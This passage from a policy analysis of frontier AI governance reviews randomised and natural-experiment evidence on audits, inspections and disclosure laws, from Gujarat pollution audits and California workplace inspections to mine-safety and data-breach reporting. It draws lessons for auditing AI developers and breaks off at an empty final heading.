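Supporters of market governance would leave much of the pressure to spend on safety to those who already lose money when an AI system fails. A bank can refuse to buy a model without an independent audit. An insurer can charge a well-run developer less, and an investor can ask to see the auditor's report before investing. Buyers, insurers and investors can change their demands faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and a developer that ignores them loses business immediately.

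Suppose an insurer covers a developer's expected losses of €30 million a year, and an honest audit finds that better controls have reduced them to €18 million. The insurer can then cut the premium by up to €12 million, which gives the developer a reason to pay for the controls. If the auditor was too lenient and the expected losses are still €30 million, the insurer loses whatever it cut from the premium, so it wants a strict auditor.

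Insurers care only about losses they have agreed to cover. Under a policy with a €500 million limit, an insurer pays the same for an accident that does €1 billion of damage as for one that does €100 billion. Investors can lose no more than the value of their shares, and buyers worry mostly about their own operations. Market pressure should therefore work best at getting developers to fix faults they already had some reason to fix, unless liability law first makes developers pay for harm to others.

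The developer usually chooses the auditor, which gives it a reason to pick a lenient one. Suppose two auditors charge the same fee, but only the strict one would find faults that cost €5 million to repair. If buyers accept either certificate, the lenient auditor is worth up to €5 million more to the developer. Strict auditors then lose clients or relax their standards, even if nobody offers a bribe. Bova et al. expect AI companies to pay more to auditors they think will judge them favourably. They also compare complacent AI auditors with the credit-rating agencies that overlooked new risks before the 2007–8 financial crisis.

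Bova et al. also suggest that companies may pay extra for a prestigious auditor, and that a developer with a more reliable evaluation could win users from its rivals. This works if buyers can tell a strict audit from a lenient one. They may learn to do so for ordinary failures, since a customer-service model that leaks data will embarrass its auditor within months. But an auditor could be lenient about rare catastrophes for years and keep a spotless record. The alternative is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors, as a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat did with pollution audits.

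With so few frontier developers, a government could also assess them itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that building a private industry of assessors from scratch may make little sense for roughly five laboratories, and that government assessment could be faster and more independent. Bova et al. find that a government regulator with equally good detection would deter more unsafe behaviour than private auditors, but would also overregulate more. Their main simulations have 50 AI companies, and paying auditors helps less when there are only about ten.

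Government assessment needs staff and equipment. The Institute for Security and Technology commented on a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few evaluators, models could therefore reach the public before it had finished testing them.

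## Randomised experiments with managers, auditors and inspectors

Companies that are audited or inspected usually differ from those that aren't, often because something has just gone wrong. Random assignment solves this problem by choosing companies by lottery, so that any later difference between two large groups comes from the audit or inspection, or from luck. Researchers have rarely run such experiments on AI, and a 2026 review of 161 studies of responsible AI practice in industry found only two controlled experiments.

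In the experiment most similar to setting a safety budget, American managers divided up hypothetical money. The research on real harm covers pollution from Indian factories and injuries in Californian workplaces, so its value here depends on how closely AI risks resemble those harms.

### Telling managers about the law

*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) recruited managers through an online survey company. It excluded people who were not managers, worked for companies with fewer than 50 employees, admitted not paying full attention or finished implausibly fast. The remaining 1,245 of 2,610 respondents all worked in healthcare, transport or retail. Most companies in these industries use AI rather than develop it, so frontier developers might react differently.

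Every manager read a paragraph about the spread of AI in business and was then randomly assigned to a group. Some read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress that would have made companies disclose how they used AI and report its effects on safety, bias and privacy to a government agency. Others read about their own industry's regulator, California's new privacy law, or laws on negligence and discrimination that already applied to AI.

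The control group's text told managers to think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy, but did not mention regulation. This was sensible because the experiment then measures the effect of mentioning the law rather than the effect of mentioning ethics.

The managers then rated the importance of five ethical issues from 1 to 5. All four messages raised the rating for safety and accidents, which averaged 3.7. The messages about existing law and privacy law also raised the rating for privacy and data security. No message had a detectable effect on concern about layoffs. Only the message about the industry's regulator had an effect on concern about bias, and it was weak.

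The messages also made managers more cautious about adopting AI. On average, they planned to use it in 3.4 business processes the following year. Reading about the Algorithmic Accountability Act cut this by 0.55, or 16 percent, and the reminder of existing law cut it by 0.62. The reminder had this effect even though it described only rules the managers already had to follow, so many had probably not been thinking about those rules. The message about the industry's regulator had a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

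A company can reduce the harm from its AI by using less of it, without spending anything on safety. If a hospital decides not to install a diagnostic tool, its patients avoid the tool's mistakes but also lose its benefits. A fall in harm after a new law could therefore mean that companies made their systems safer or that they stopped using some of them.

### Two or three percentage points for strategy

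The managers also divided a hypothetical AI budget among six kinds of expense. The table shows the average share across all managers and the percentage-point change each message produced relative to the control group.

| Expense | Average share | Algorithmic Accountability Act | Industry's regulator | Existing law | Privacy law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 22.4% | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
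| Hiring staff to run AI systems | 18.8% | +2.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Training current employees | 16.4% | −2.3 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −1.7 |
| Buying AI software | 15.0% | −1.7 | −1.9 | −2.0 | −1.1 |
| Developing AI strategy | 14.6% | +3.0 | +2.2 | +2.7 | +0.4 |
| Computing and data | 12.9% | −1.2 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 |

Three of the messages raised the share of the budget allocated to strategy by two to three percentage points, or $20,000 to $30,000 of a $1 million budget. Most of this money would otherwise have gone to training employees to use AI and buying software.

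These shifts are less certain than they look. Even if the messages did nothing, about one of the table's 24 changes would be significant at the usual 5 percent level by chance. Only one is, the rise of 3.0 points for strategy among managers who read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Six changes pass a looser 10 percent test, which two or three would pass by chance. Those six include all three of the larger rises for strategy, which makes the pattern more believable than any single number, although all three rely on the same control group.

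Even if the rise is real, spending on AI strategy isn't necessarily spending on safety. The survey described this expense as developing an AI strategy "compatible with the company's overall business strategy". A manager could have been thinking of a consultant who looks for profitable uses of AI, a lawyer who interprets the bill, or an engineer who plans safety tests. None of the six categories was for testing, security, monitoring or audits, so managers who wanted to pay for those had to put the money under another category. *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the experiment, refers to "AI strategy including ethical issues", which is broader than the wording of the budget question.

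The managers also said how many dollars they would budget for AI in total, and none of the messages had a significant effect on the amount. These answers are hard to trust because their geometric mean was only about $13,000, and some managers may have answered in thousands of dollars. When Lee and colleagues kept only answers of $10,000 or more, the message about the industry's regulator appeared to raise budgets by about 38 percent. But this is weak evidence that regulation raises spending, because selecting managers by their budget answers undoes some of the benefit of assigning the messages at random.

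Managers who read about existing law or privacy law were more inclined to hire additional managers, but their plans to hire technical workers did not change significantly. The benefit depends on whether the new managers can delay a release or only sign forms.

Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*, a summary by the researchers, notes that the findings concern intentions, not behaviour. The average manager spent about seven minutes on the survey and lost nothing by moving money from training to strategy in their answers. A real budget needs a finance chief's approval, and other departments compete for the same money. The effect of reading one paragraph may also fade within days, whereas a law stays in force and managers keep getting reminders of it.

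### A strong reaction from firms the bill would mostly have spared

Managers at companies with less than $10 million in revenue reacted more strongly than those at larger companies. Each of the four messages made them plan roughly a fifth fewer uses of AI, while the effects at larger companies were smaller and could be due to chance. After reading about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, managers at small companies moved 5.8 percentage points of the budget into strategy and took 4.6 points from training. Managers at larger companies left strategy's share of the budget unchanged and moved 5.4 points into hiring staff to run AI systems.

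The usual explanation is that small companies have less money to spare for compliance, and Brookings describes the trade-off between concern for ethics and use of AI as more pronounced in smaller firms. But the experiment may overstate how much the actual bill would have discouraged them, because most of the small companies would have been exempt and the message didn't mention this. The bill would have covered only companies with at least $50 million in annual receipts or personal information on more than a million consumers. The experiment also suggests that an exemption helps only if managers know about it.

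The transport managers' answers raise a similar doubt about what the experiment measured. Those told about their industry's regulator read that it wanted to remove unnecessary barriers and preferred voluntary guidance to rules that might stifle innovation. This should have lowered the penalty they expected, if it changed it at all. Yet they put 6.8 percentage points more into strategy than transport managers in the control group and rated safety as more important. Only about 230 managers worked in transport, spread over five groups, so these estimates are uncertain. Still, they fit the idea that mentioning a regulator prompts managers to think about safety, whatever the regulator intends to do. A cost-minimising firm's calculation of expected penalties doesn't explain the result.

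### Auditors who reported what factories wanted

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. The factory chose and paid the auditor, just as AI developers will under the Illinois law. As safeguards, auditors needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report.

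*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial with 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. A lottery put about half of the plants into a new audit system and left the rest in the old one, which let the researchers check how reliable the old reports were. Factories in the old system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the required measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, and many auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

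Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants in the old system were within the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, and that 73 percent were between three quarters of the limit and the limit. When independent engineers measured the same chimneys towards the end of the trial's second year, they found 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit. The auditors had apparently picked numbers that were low enough to pass but high enough to look plausible. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings falsely showed compliance.

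The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers', and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

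The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants in the new one. This makes it unlikely that the reduction came from the trial attracting more honest auditors.

The researchers cannot say which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The earlier model of auditor pay relied on the assumption that the government could find out what an auditor had missed, and the back-checks gave it a way to do so.

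### Cleaner factories, but hardly more legal ones

The new system made reports more honest and also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, the researchers had engineers measure pollution at plants in both groups, and the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

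A few extremely dirty plants in the control group account for part of this result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They preferred the larger estimate because those plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Pollution fell without much change in compliance because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and many of them were still over the limit. For example, a plant that cuts its pollution from twelve times the limit to six helps its neighbours a lot but still breaks the law. Anyone who judged the reform by counting compliant plants would have concluded that it had failed.

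The dirtiest plants responded because, once auditors reported truthfully, only extreme polluters had much to fear from the regulator. It used its most severe sanctions, a closure warning or an order to cut off utilities, in over 70 percent of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of its actions against plants at less than one and a half times the limit.

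In the year before the trial, the regulator had used these sanctions, cutting off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants that later submitted audits. The fines in the American frontier AI laws would hurt an AI developer far less than losing power to a data centre. Honest auditing might therefore change its behaviour less than it changed a textile factory's, unless customers, insurers or courts also act on the reports.

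Duflo and her colleagues estimated that better audits had a gross cost of about $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300, but they call the calculation tentative. It relies on borrowed estimates of pollution damage, and it includes what factories spent on pollution equipment but not the cost of running it.

Two limits matter for anyone copying the reform. Each year, about 30 percent of the plants submitted no audit under both the old and new systems, even though they could be closed for it. The trial also lasted only two years, and the engineers who checked the auditors might eventually have started colluding with them, as the auditors had once done with the factories.

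### Why more inspections did less

The same researchers and regulator also tested whether more frequent government inspections would reduce pollution. The extra inspections had little effect on average emissions (Duflo, Greenstone and Pande, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

The extra inspections went to plants chosen at random, whereas the regulator normally concentrates on the plants it suspects most. It visits half the plants less than once a year but may make ten visits a year to those it expects to be dirtiest. The researchers' simulations suggest that an inspection at a plant the regulator chooses reduces pollution three times as much as one at a plant chosen at random.

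Suppose that 5 plants out of 100 are polluting so badly that the regulator would threaten to close them. Twenty extra visits to randomly chosen plants will reach one of those five on average, and the other nineteen will find plants that are clean or that break the rules by too little to attract a serious penalty. The extra visits therefore hardly change the expected penalty for most of the plants.

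The audit reform instead improved the information from a whole group of plants that already had to be audited, so the regulator could see which ones were far over the limit. The inspection study also finds that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Together, the two trials suggest that a government with a fixed budget should first make sure existing reports are accurate, then send inspectors where those reports show the most danger.

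That advice needs some adjustment for frontier AI, where a regulator could visit every large developer in a month. It would have to choose which models and safeguards to inspect, rather than which companies. An inspector who spends a day on minor errors in a safety framework has less time to check whether anyone can copy the model's weights.

### Fewer injuries after a surprise visit

Random inspections reduced worker injuries in California. Between 1996 and 2006, the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen.

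Levine (2012) presented the results to Congress in testimony with the same title. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of workers' compensation claims by 26 percent. The larger fall in cost suggests that inspections did more to prevent expensive injuries than minor ones. The reduction appeared to last at least five years, the longest period studied.

They counted injuries from compensation claims rather than from the logs that employers keep for the safety agency. Inspectors often find gaps in those logs and tell the employer to fill them, so a workplace can appear more dangerous after an inspection because it has started recording accidents properly. Levine gives the example of very large factories in the late 1980s, whose reported injury rates more than doubled after the government fined a few of them heavily for poor record-keeping.

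AI incident reports will have the same problem. A developer that improves its monitoring may report twenty incidents where it used to report five, even if its systems have become safer. Compensation claims solved this problem in California because injured workers had their own reason to file them. Complaints or lawsuits might be the nearest equivalent for an AI system that discriminates against job applicants, but many applicants never learn that software rejected them.

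The inspections didn't noticeably damage the companies. By 2006, 4.4 percent of inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The best estimate for employment was a rise of 2.7 percent, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.5 percent to a rise of 5.8 percent, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The estimate for sales was less precise, and the data are consistent with a fall of 8 percent.

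Levine calculates that a 26 percent reduction saved the average employer and its insurer about $6,600 a year in compensation costs, or $33,000 over five years. His higher estimate of $98,000 to $197,000 adds indirect costs such as lost production. It relies on an insurer's survey in which executives guessed the size of those indirect costs, so the smaller figure is safer.

If repairs saved this much money, a cost-minimising employer should have made them without an inspection. Some employers probably didn't know about the hazards, or knew and never got round to fixing them. In that case, the inspector helped mainly by pointing out the problem, and the fine mattered less. The study cannot settle this, because it measured injuries and company finances but not what employers spent on safety. The manager survey, by contrast, recorded intended spending but did not measure harm.

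The study is also less like a randomised trial than its title suggests. Levine calls randomised evidence of this kind the "gold standard", but a US Department of Labor review with the same title rates the study's causal evidence as only moderate. Cal/OSHA chose workplaces by lottery, but the researchers didn't have the full list it drew from, so they had to build a comparison group from uninspected firms of similar size in the same industry and region. That group might have included workplaces that the lottery selected but inspectors decided not to visit.

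The department is right about the design, but the objection probably doesn't overturn the result. Injuries in the two groups had similar levels and trends before the inspections and diverged afterwards. The comparison would be badly wrong only if something else had made the inspected workplaces safer at about the time the inspectors arrived.

One likely reason random visits worked in California but not in Gujarat is that employers pay for some of the injuries at their own workplaces, through insurance premiums and lost production, while a factory's neighbours bear most of the harm from its pollution. A Californian employer who learned of a dangerous machine therefore had a reason to repair it even if the fine was small. Employers in California may also have learned more from the visits than factory owners in Gujarat, who already knew about their smoke, because the researchers compared the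 inspected Californian workplaces with ones that had gone at least two years without an inspection.

If this is correct, light inspections of AI developers, like market pressure, should work best on faults that also hurt the developer.

### Which AI risks somebody could measure twice

Gujarat's reform worked because a second engineer could return to the same chimney a few days later and get a comparable reading. Some AI tests can be repeated in the same way. Two testers can give the same hiring software the same 10,000 applications and compare the gaps they find between men and women. They can also try the same list of attacks on a chatbot's filter, or check whether former employees can still log in to a server.

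A government could copy the Gujarat system for such tests almost unchanged. It would assign testers by lottery, pay them from a fund that all the companies contribute to, and have a second tester repeat one test in five as a back-check. Both testers would have to test the same version of the system, since a developer may update a model several times between the audit and the back-check. Factories in Gujarat knew the date of an audit in advance and could have run their pollution controls harder that day. An AI company could similarly give the auditor a version with stricter filters than the one its customers use, so the back-check should use the public version.

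Back-checks work less well when the auditor has to make a judgement. Suppose an auditor concludes that a model is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, and a second auditor disagrees. Nobody can look up the right answer to decide whether to dock the first auditor's pay. If the government paid them to agree, both would learn to give the conventional answer. Auditors in Gujarat did roughly this under the old system when they reported readings just below the limit.

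Actual disasters are also too rare to serve as the outcome of a trial. Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance of a serious theft of model weights in a given year, and good audits halve this to 1 percent. A trial would need about 2,300 developers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect within a year. Even if all five or so frontier laboratories took part and their risks never changed, they would need more than 900 years to provide the same amount of data.

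Experiments on ordinary AI products are much more feasible, because thousands of companies use software to screen job applicants or answer customers, and mistakes are frequent enough to count. Such a trial could measure whether independent auditors reduce discrimination or bad advice. It couldn't show that they prevent catastrophes, because companies' incentives and the skills auditors need are different there.

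For rare risks, researchers could at least test the auditors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever pays a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI developer could agree to let a government team plant faults before an audit, such as an account with too much access to the model's weights or a safety test with altered results. If one group of auditors found eight out of ten planted faults and another found three, the government would learn which auditors to trust without waiting for a theft. The government could also set auditors' fees and working conditions at random to find out what makes them look harder.

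## Disclosure and audit laws in mining, data security and accounting

Governments almost never choose at random which companies a law will cover, so natural experiments compare organisations on either side of a legal boundary, such as a starting date, a state border or a size threshold. The comparison is fair if the organisations did not choose their side and nothing else that affects the outcome changes at the same boundary.

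### Fined $39,000 or $41,000

In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace-safety agency, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent these to local newspapers and trade magazines. The south-eastern office was already doing this. When it fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 in April 2009, the local paper reported it the same day.

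*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) tested whether publicity about OSHA fines changed what other employers did. Fines just above a certain cutoff were much more likely to make the news than fines just below it, but the workplaces fined were probably similar (one fined $41,000 and one fined $39,000, for example). The study looked at workplaces in the same sector as a fined workplace and within 5 km of it, and compared those near a fine just above the cutoff with those near a fine just below it.

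Over the next three years, inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations per visit near workplaces just above the cutoff than near those just below it. This difference understates the effect of a press release, because OSHA's offices often ignored their own rule, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. If press releases caused the whole difference, each one reduced violations by 0.45 ÷ 0.26, or about 1.7 per visit. That would be a 73 percent reduction from the average of 2.36 violations among employers near workplaces just below the cutoff.

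Well-connected employers do not seem to have negotiated fines down from, say, $41,000 to $39,000, which would have invalidated the comparison. OSHA never announced the cutoff, and Johnson found no unusual cluster of fines just below it. When Johnson tested made-up cutoffs at other amounts, there was no effect. Before 2009, when only the New England and south-eastern offices used the $40,000 rule, the effect appeared only in those regions.

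The evidence on accidents is weaker. Inspections prompted by a death, or by injuries that put three or more workers in hospital, were 47 percent rarer around the workplaces just above the cutoff. Dividing by 0.26 again would mean that each press release prevented more of these accidents than the comparison group had, which is impossible. Publicity may well have prevented some serious accidents, but the true effect must be smaller than this estimate.

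The published version, Johnson (2020), estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release. The 2017 paper put the number at 40 or more, counting only the effect on employers within 5 km, and slides by Johnson (2022) show effects up to 50 km away. Even by the lower estimate, a press release is a very cheap way to improve compliance.

Employers seem to have been worried mainly about their own workers. Employers in areas with weak unions made no improvement, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study. Employers also fixed hazards that the press release hadn't mentioned, so they weren't just preparing for what they thought inspectors would check next.

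### Mine records that investors could already have read

A reporting requirement can work even if it reveals nothing new. The federal mine-safety agency has published every American mine's violations and injuries on its website since 2000. After a disaster killed 29 miners at West Virginia's Upper Big Branch mine in April 2010, Congress made mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeat part of this record in their financial reports. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) lists the required information, including specified violations, legal actions and deaths. Owners must also file a notice within four business days if an inspector finds an imminent danger.

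Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared about 2,700 mines whose owners had this duty with about 23,500 whose owners did not. Unusually, they could measure compliance, harm and part of the cost.

| Outcome | Change relative to other mines |
|---|---|
| Violations cited per hour of inspection | −11% |
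| Injuries causing at least a week's absence, permanent disability or death, per hour worked | −13% |
| Coal mined per hour worked | −7.1% |

The changes in the first two rows led to the fall in productivity in the last row, because a crew that stops to check a roof digs less coal. Christensen and colleagues assume that a miner earns $25 an hour and produces four tons an hour worth $50 each, which makes labour 12.5 percent of revenue. A 7.1 percent fall in productivity then costs about 0.9 percent of revenue. *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from Chicago Booth, where most of the researchers worked, mistakenly gives 0.9 percent as the fall in productivity itself. An AI developer would bear a similar cost if safety checks left its engineers less time to train models.

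The disaster that prompted the law could also explain the results. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran and colleagues (2015) found that in the second year after a disaster, accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18 to 80 percent and productivity fell by 11 percent. They valued the lost production at 2.5 times the gain in safety, so making a mine safer is not necessarily worth the lost production.

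Comparing the two groups of mines removes the effect of the disaster only if both groups reacted to it equally, and companies with public shareholders might have reacted more. Christensen and colleagues checked this with the Sago mine disaster of 2006, which led to a law covering all mines, and found that the two groups responded alike. This supports the assumption, although one earlier disaster is weak evidence. The researchers also considered whether inspectors had become more lenient and were recording serious violations as minor ones. That would have increased the number of minor violations, but it fell too.

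Investors were probably part of the reason. When a company filed a notice of an imminent-danger order, its share price fell by 0.41 percent on average, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $41 million, or about forty times California's maximum fine for a frontier developer. Investors reacted less when the same kind of order appeared only on the government website.

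### Servers ten days newer

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell customers when someone had accessed their personal data without authorisation. Legislators hoped that fear of embarrassment would make companies spend more on security. Murciano-Goroff (2019) tested this in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment* by measuring the age of the software that runs companies' websites. Updating this software takes staff time and may take the site offline, so its age is the closest these studies come to a direct measure of safety spending.

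The data came from the Internet Archive, a non-profit that saves copies of web pages along with technical information, often including the software version. Murciano-Goroff compared Californian businesses with mostly local customers, such as restaurants, florists and nursing homes, with the same kinds of business elsewhere. A florist in Ohio, for example, had few Californian customers and little reason to care about the law. The study left out the states bordering California.

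The law made server software about ten days (0.33 months) newer among businesses using Apache, a free and popular web server program. That is 1.7 percent of the software's average age of 19 months. The estimate rises to 2.7 percent if all the businesses that hid their version number were fully up to date. At businesses with more than 250 employees, the law made the software about a month and a half newer. Murciano-Goroff found no clear effect among users of Microsoft's server program, but those servers reveal only major versions, so smaller security updates would not have shown up.

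Some businesses outside California may also have updated their software because of the law, which would make the true effect larger. Still, a ten-day improvement is very small. In separate data from 2005 to 2018, businesses with older software were more likely to suffer a publicly reported hack. If the old software caused those hacks, the improvement would have cut the odds of such a hack by about 0.3 percent for the average business and 1.4 percent for a large one.

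Server software is only one part of a security budget, and companies may have spent more on other parts. Murciano-Goroff cites a 2011 study by Miller and Tucker, which found that organisations encrypted more data in states whose laws excused them from reporting the loss of encrypted data. An exemption can therefore affect which security measures organisations spend money on. This is useful if the exempted measure protects people, but wasteful if its main effect is that the company doesn't have to notify its customers.

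### More reports, fewer breaches, or both

By the end of 2009, 45 states had breach disclosure laws. Because the laws took effect on different dates, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, could compare identity-theft complaints in states that had a law and states that didn't have one yet. The estimated reduction was 5.7 percent in a draft of the study and 6.1 percent in the published version, as quoted by Murciano-Goroff. States with the most identity theft did not pass laws sooner, which matters because the comparison would be misleading if high levels of theft had prompted the laws.

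The effect is puzzlingly large. The complaints covered identity theft of every kind, including theft that began with a stolen wallet, and company breaches caused at most about 30 percent of the cases with a known cause. To reduce the total by 5.7 percent, the laws would have had to reduce breach-related theft by nearly a fifth. Companies did not achieve that by updating their servers ten days sooner. Customers who received a warning may have protected themselves by freezing their credit records, and Romanosky and colleagues could not separate this effect from that of better security at the companies. The estimate may also be too high.

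Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, also found less identity theft from 2005 to 2010, but no significant change over the whole period to 2019. They found no reduction in the number or size of breaches. By contrast, *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports significantly fewer breaches after the laws. It also finds that the companies affected were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to repair weaknesses in their IT controls.

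Breach counts are a poor way to settle this, because the laws also force companies to reveal breaches they would once have kept quiet. If the true number fell from 100 to 80 a year while the share made public rose from half to three quarters, the public count would rise from 50 to 60. Vaaler and Greenwood could therefore have missed a real improvement. It is harder to see how increased disclosure could produce the fall in the other study, unless companies got better at deciding that an incident didn't legally count.

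Another weakness of comparisons between states is that breach laws apply according to where customers live. A retailer with customers in every state had to obey California's law from 2003, so little changed for it when Ohio passed its own law. A study that treats Ohio's law as a new pressure on that retailer will find almost no effect.

### Customers who kept shopping

Breach disclosure laws are supposed to work partly by prompting customers to leave companies that lose their data. In 2014 the hardware chain Home Depot learned that thieves had stolen 56 million of its customers' card numbers. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) compared 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, its main rival, with 114 that had no Lowe's that close. Customers who wanted to punish Home Depot could do so most easily at the stores near a Lowe's.

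Hydari and colleagues found no loss of sales in the eleven weeks after news of the breach broke. Sales varied so much that a fall of 15 percent would be hard to rule out, but the more precise count of store visits makes a fall of more than about 5 percent unlikely. The study covers one breach at one company, and a stolen card number is a nuisance for the customer, while the bank usually covers the loss. People might react differently if an AI product had harmed them. Even so, a finance chief who knows this evidence will not budget for a large loss of customers.

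A company can also prepare for a breach without making one less likely. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* finds that companies held more cash after their states passed breach laws, and that companies that had suffered a breach also cut investment. Holding more cash is a cost of the law and may make sense for shareholders, but it does not protect the people whose data the company stores.

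### Auditing the controls behind the accounts

Accounting offers the closest precedent for Illinois's annual audit of AI developers. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess the internal controls that keep their accounts accurate, and the outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls. An auditor might check whether the same employee can both approve a payment and send it.

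Companies whose outside shareholders held less than $75 million of shares could delay complying with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used this threshold to compare small companies that had to comply with similar ones that could wait. Complying made companies report their profits more cautiously, as Congress had intended. It also imposed substantial costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies. Market value reflects shareholders' gains and losses, but not any benefit to employees, lenders or people who would otherwise have bought shares in a fraudulent company.

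Unlike OSHA's cutoff, the $75 million line was public, and some companies apparently took steps to stay below it. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that companies under the line invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reported lower earnings. This avoidance is a drawback of the exemption, and it makes comparisons across the line less reliable because some companies chose which side to be on.

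An AI developer is unlikely to turn away customers just to keep its revenue below the $500 million threshold in the state laws. A threshold based on computing power is easier to avoid, because a developer can make a training run slightly smaller.

When a company's accounts turn out to be wrong, the company generally has to publish corrected ones, and regulators can then ask why the auditor approved the originals. AI auditing lacks this check because nobody publishes corrected versions of safety tests.

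### Emissions that fell on paper

Since 1987, American factories have had to report their toxic chemical releases to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Romanosky and colleagues cite research showing that the first reports reduced companies' share prices by 0.3 percent on average, and that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions the most. Supporters of disclosure often treat the large fall in reported releases since then as proof that publicity works.

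But factories produce these numbers themselves. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does not require them to measure anything for the inventory, and a factory without suitable measurements may submit "reasonable estimates." A factory can therefore report a large reduction when only its method of calculation has changed. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared reported air emissions with readings from the EPA's own pollution monitors. When companies reported large reductions, the monitors did not always show matching ones.

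Some of the real reductions had other causes. The economist Linda Bui studied oil refineries, accounting for differences in state rules on toxic chemicals and for regulations on other pollutants. She concludes that disclosure may have contributed to the fall in reported releases but was not enough to explain it. The reporting rules also changed in December 2006, when a new rule let more factories replace the detailed form for some chemicals with a short certificate, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Totals based on the detailed forms would then omit releases that were still going into the air.

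AI developers' test results could mislead in the same way. Suppose a developer reports that its model helped with 4 percent of dangerous requests last year and 2 percent this year. The safeguards may have improved, or the developer may have used easier requests. A reader can tell which happened only if someone outside the company runs the same requests on both models, much as Gujarat's engineers went back to the same chimneys.

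### Which promises companies keep

Symbolic compliance is easiest when a company writes its own promise and nobody checks it. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which American industrial plants improved after they committed to policing their own compliance with the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

Plants were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to if they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because their managers already believed in self-policing. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through. Self-policing therefore worked worst at the plants that most needed to change, and Short and Toffel conclude that it cannot replace enforcement.

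Their study provides weaker evidence than a comparison at a cutoff, because the plants chose whether to make a promise. A well-run plant may promise readily but would have improved anyway. Regulators can still use the difference in follow-through between good and bad compliers to decide whose promises to check first.

The White House accord meets only part of this description. The AI companies signed it without the threat of a legal penalty, but no regulator closely monitors whether they keep it. California's law goes further by making a developer's own safety framework enforceable. It would produce the close supervision that Short and Toffel describe only if officials looked for violations without waiting for an incident.

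### What AI rules have and lack

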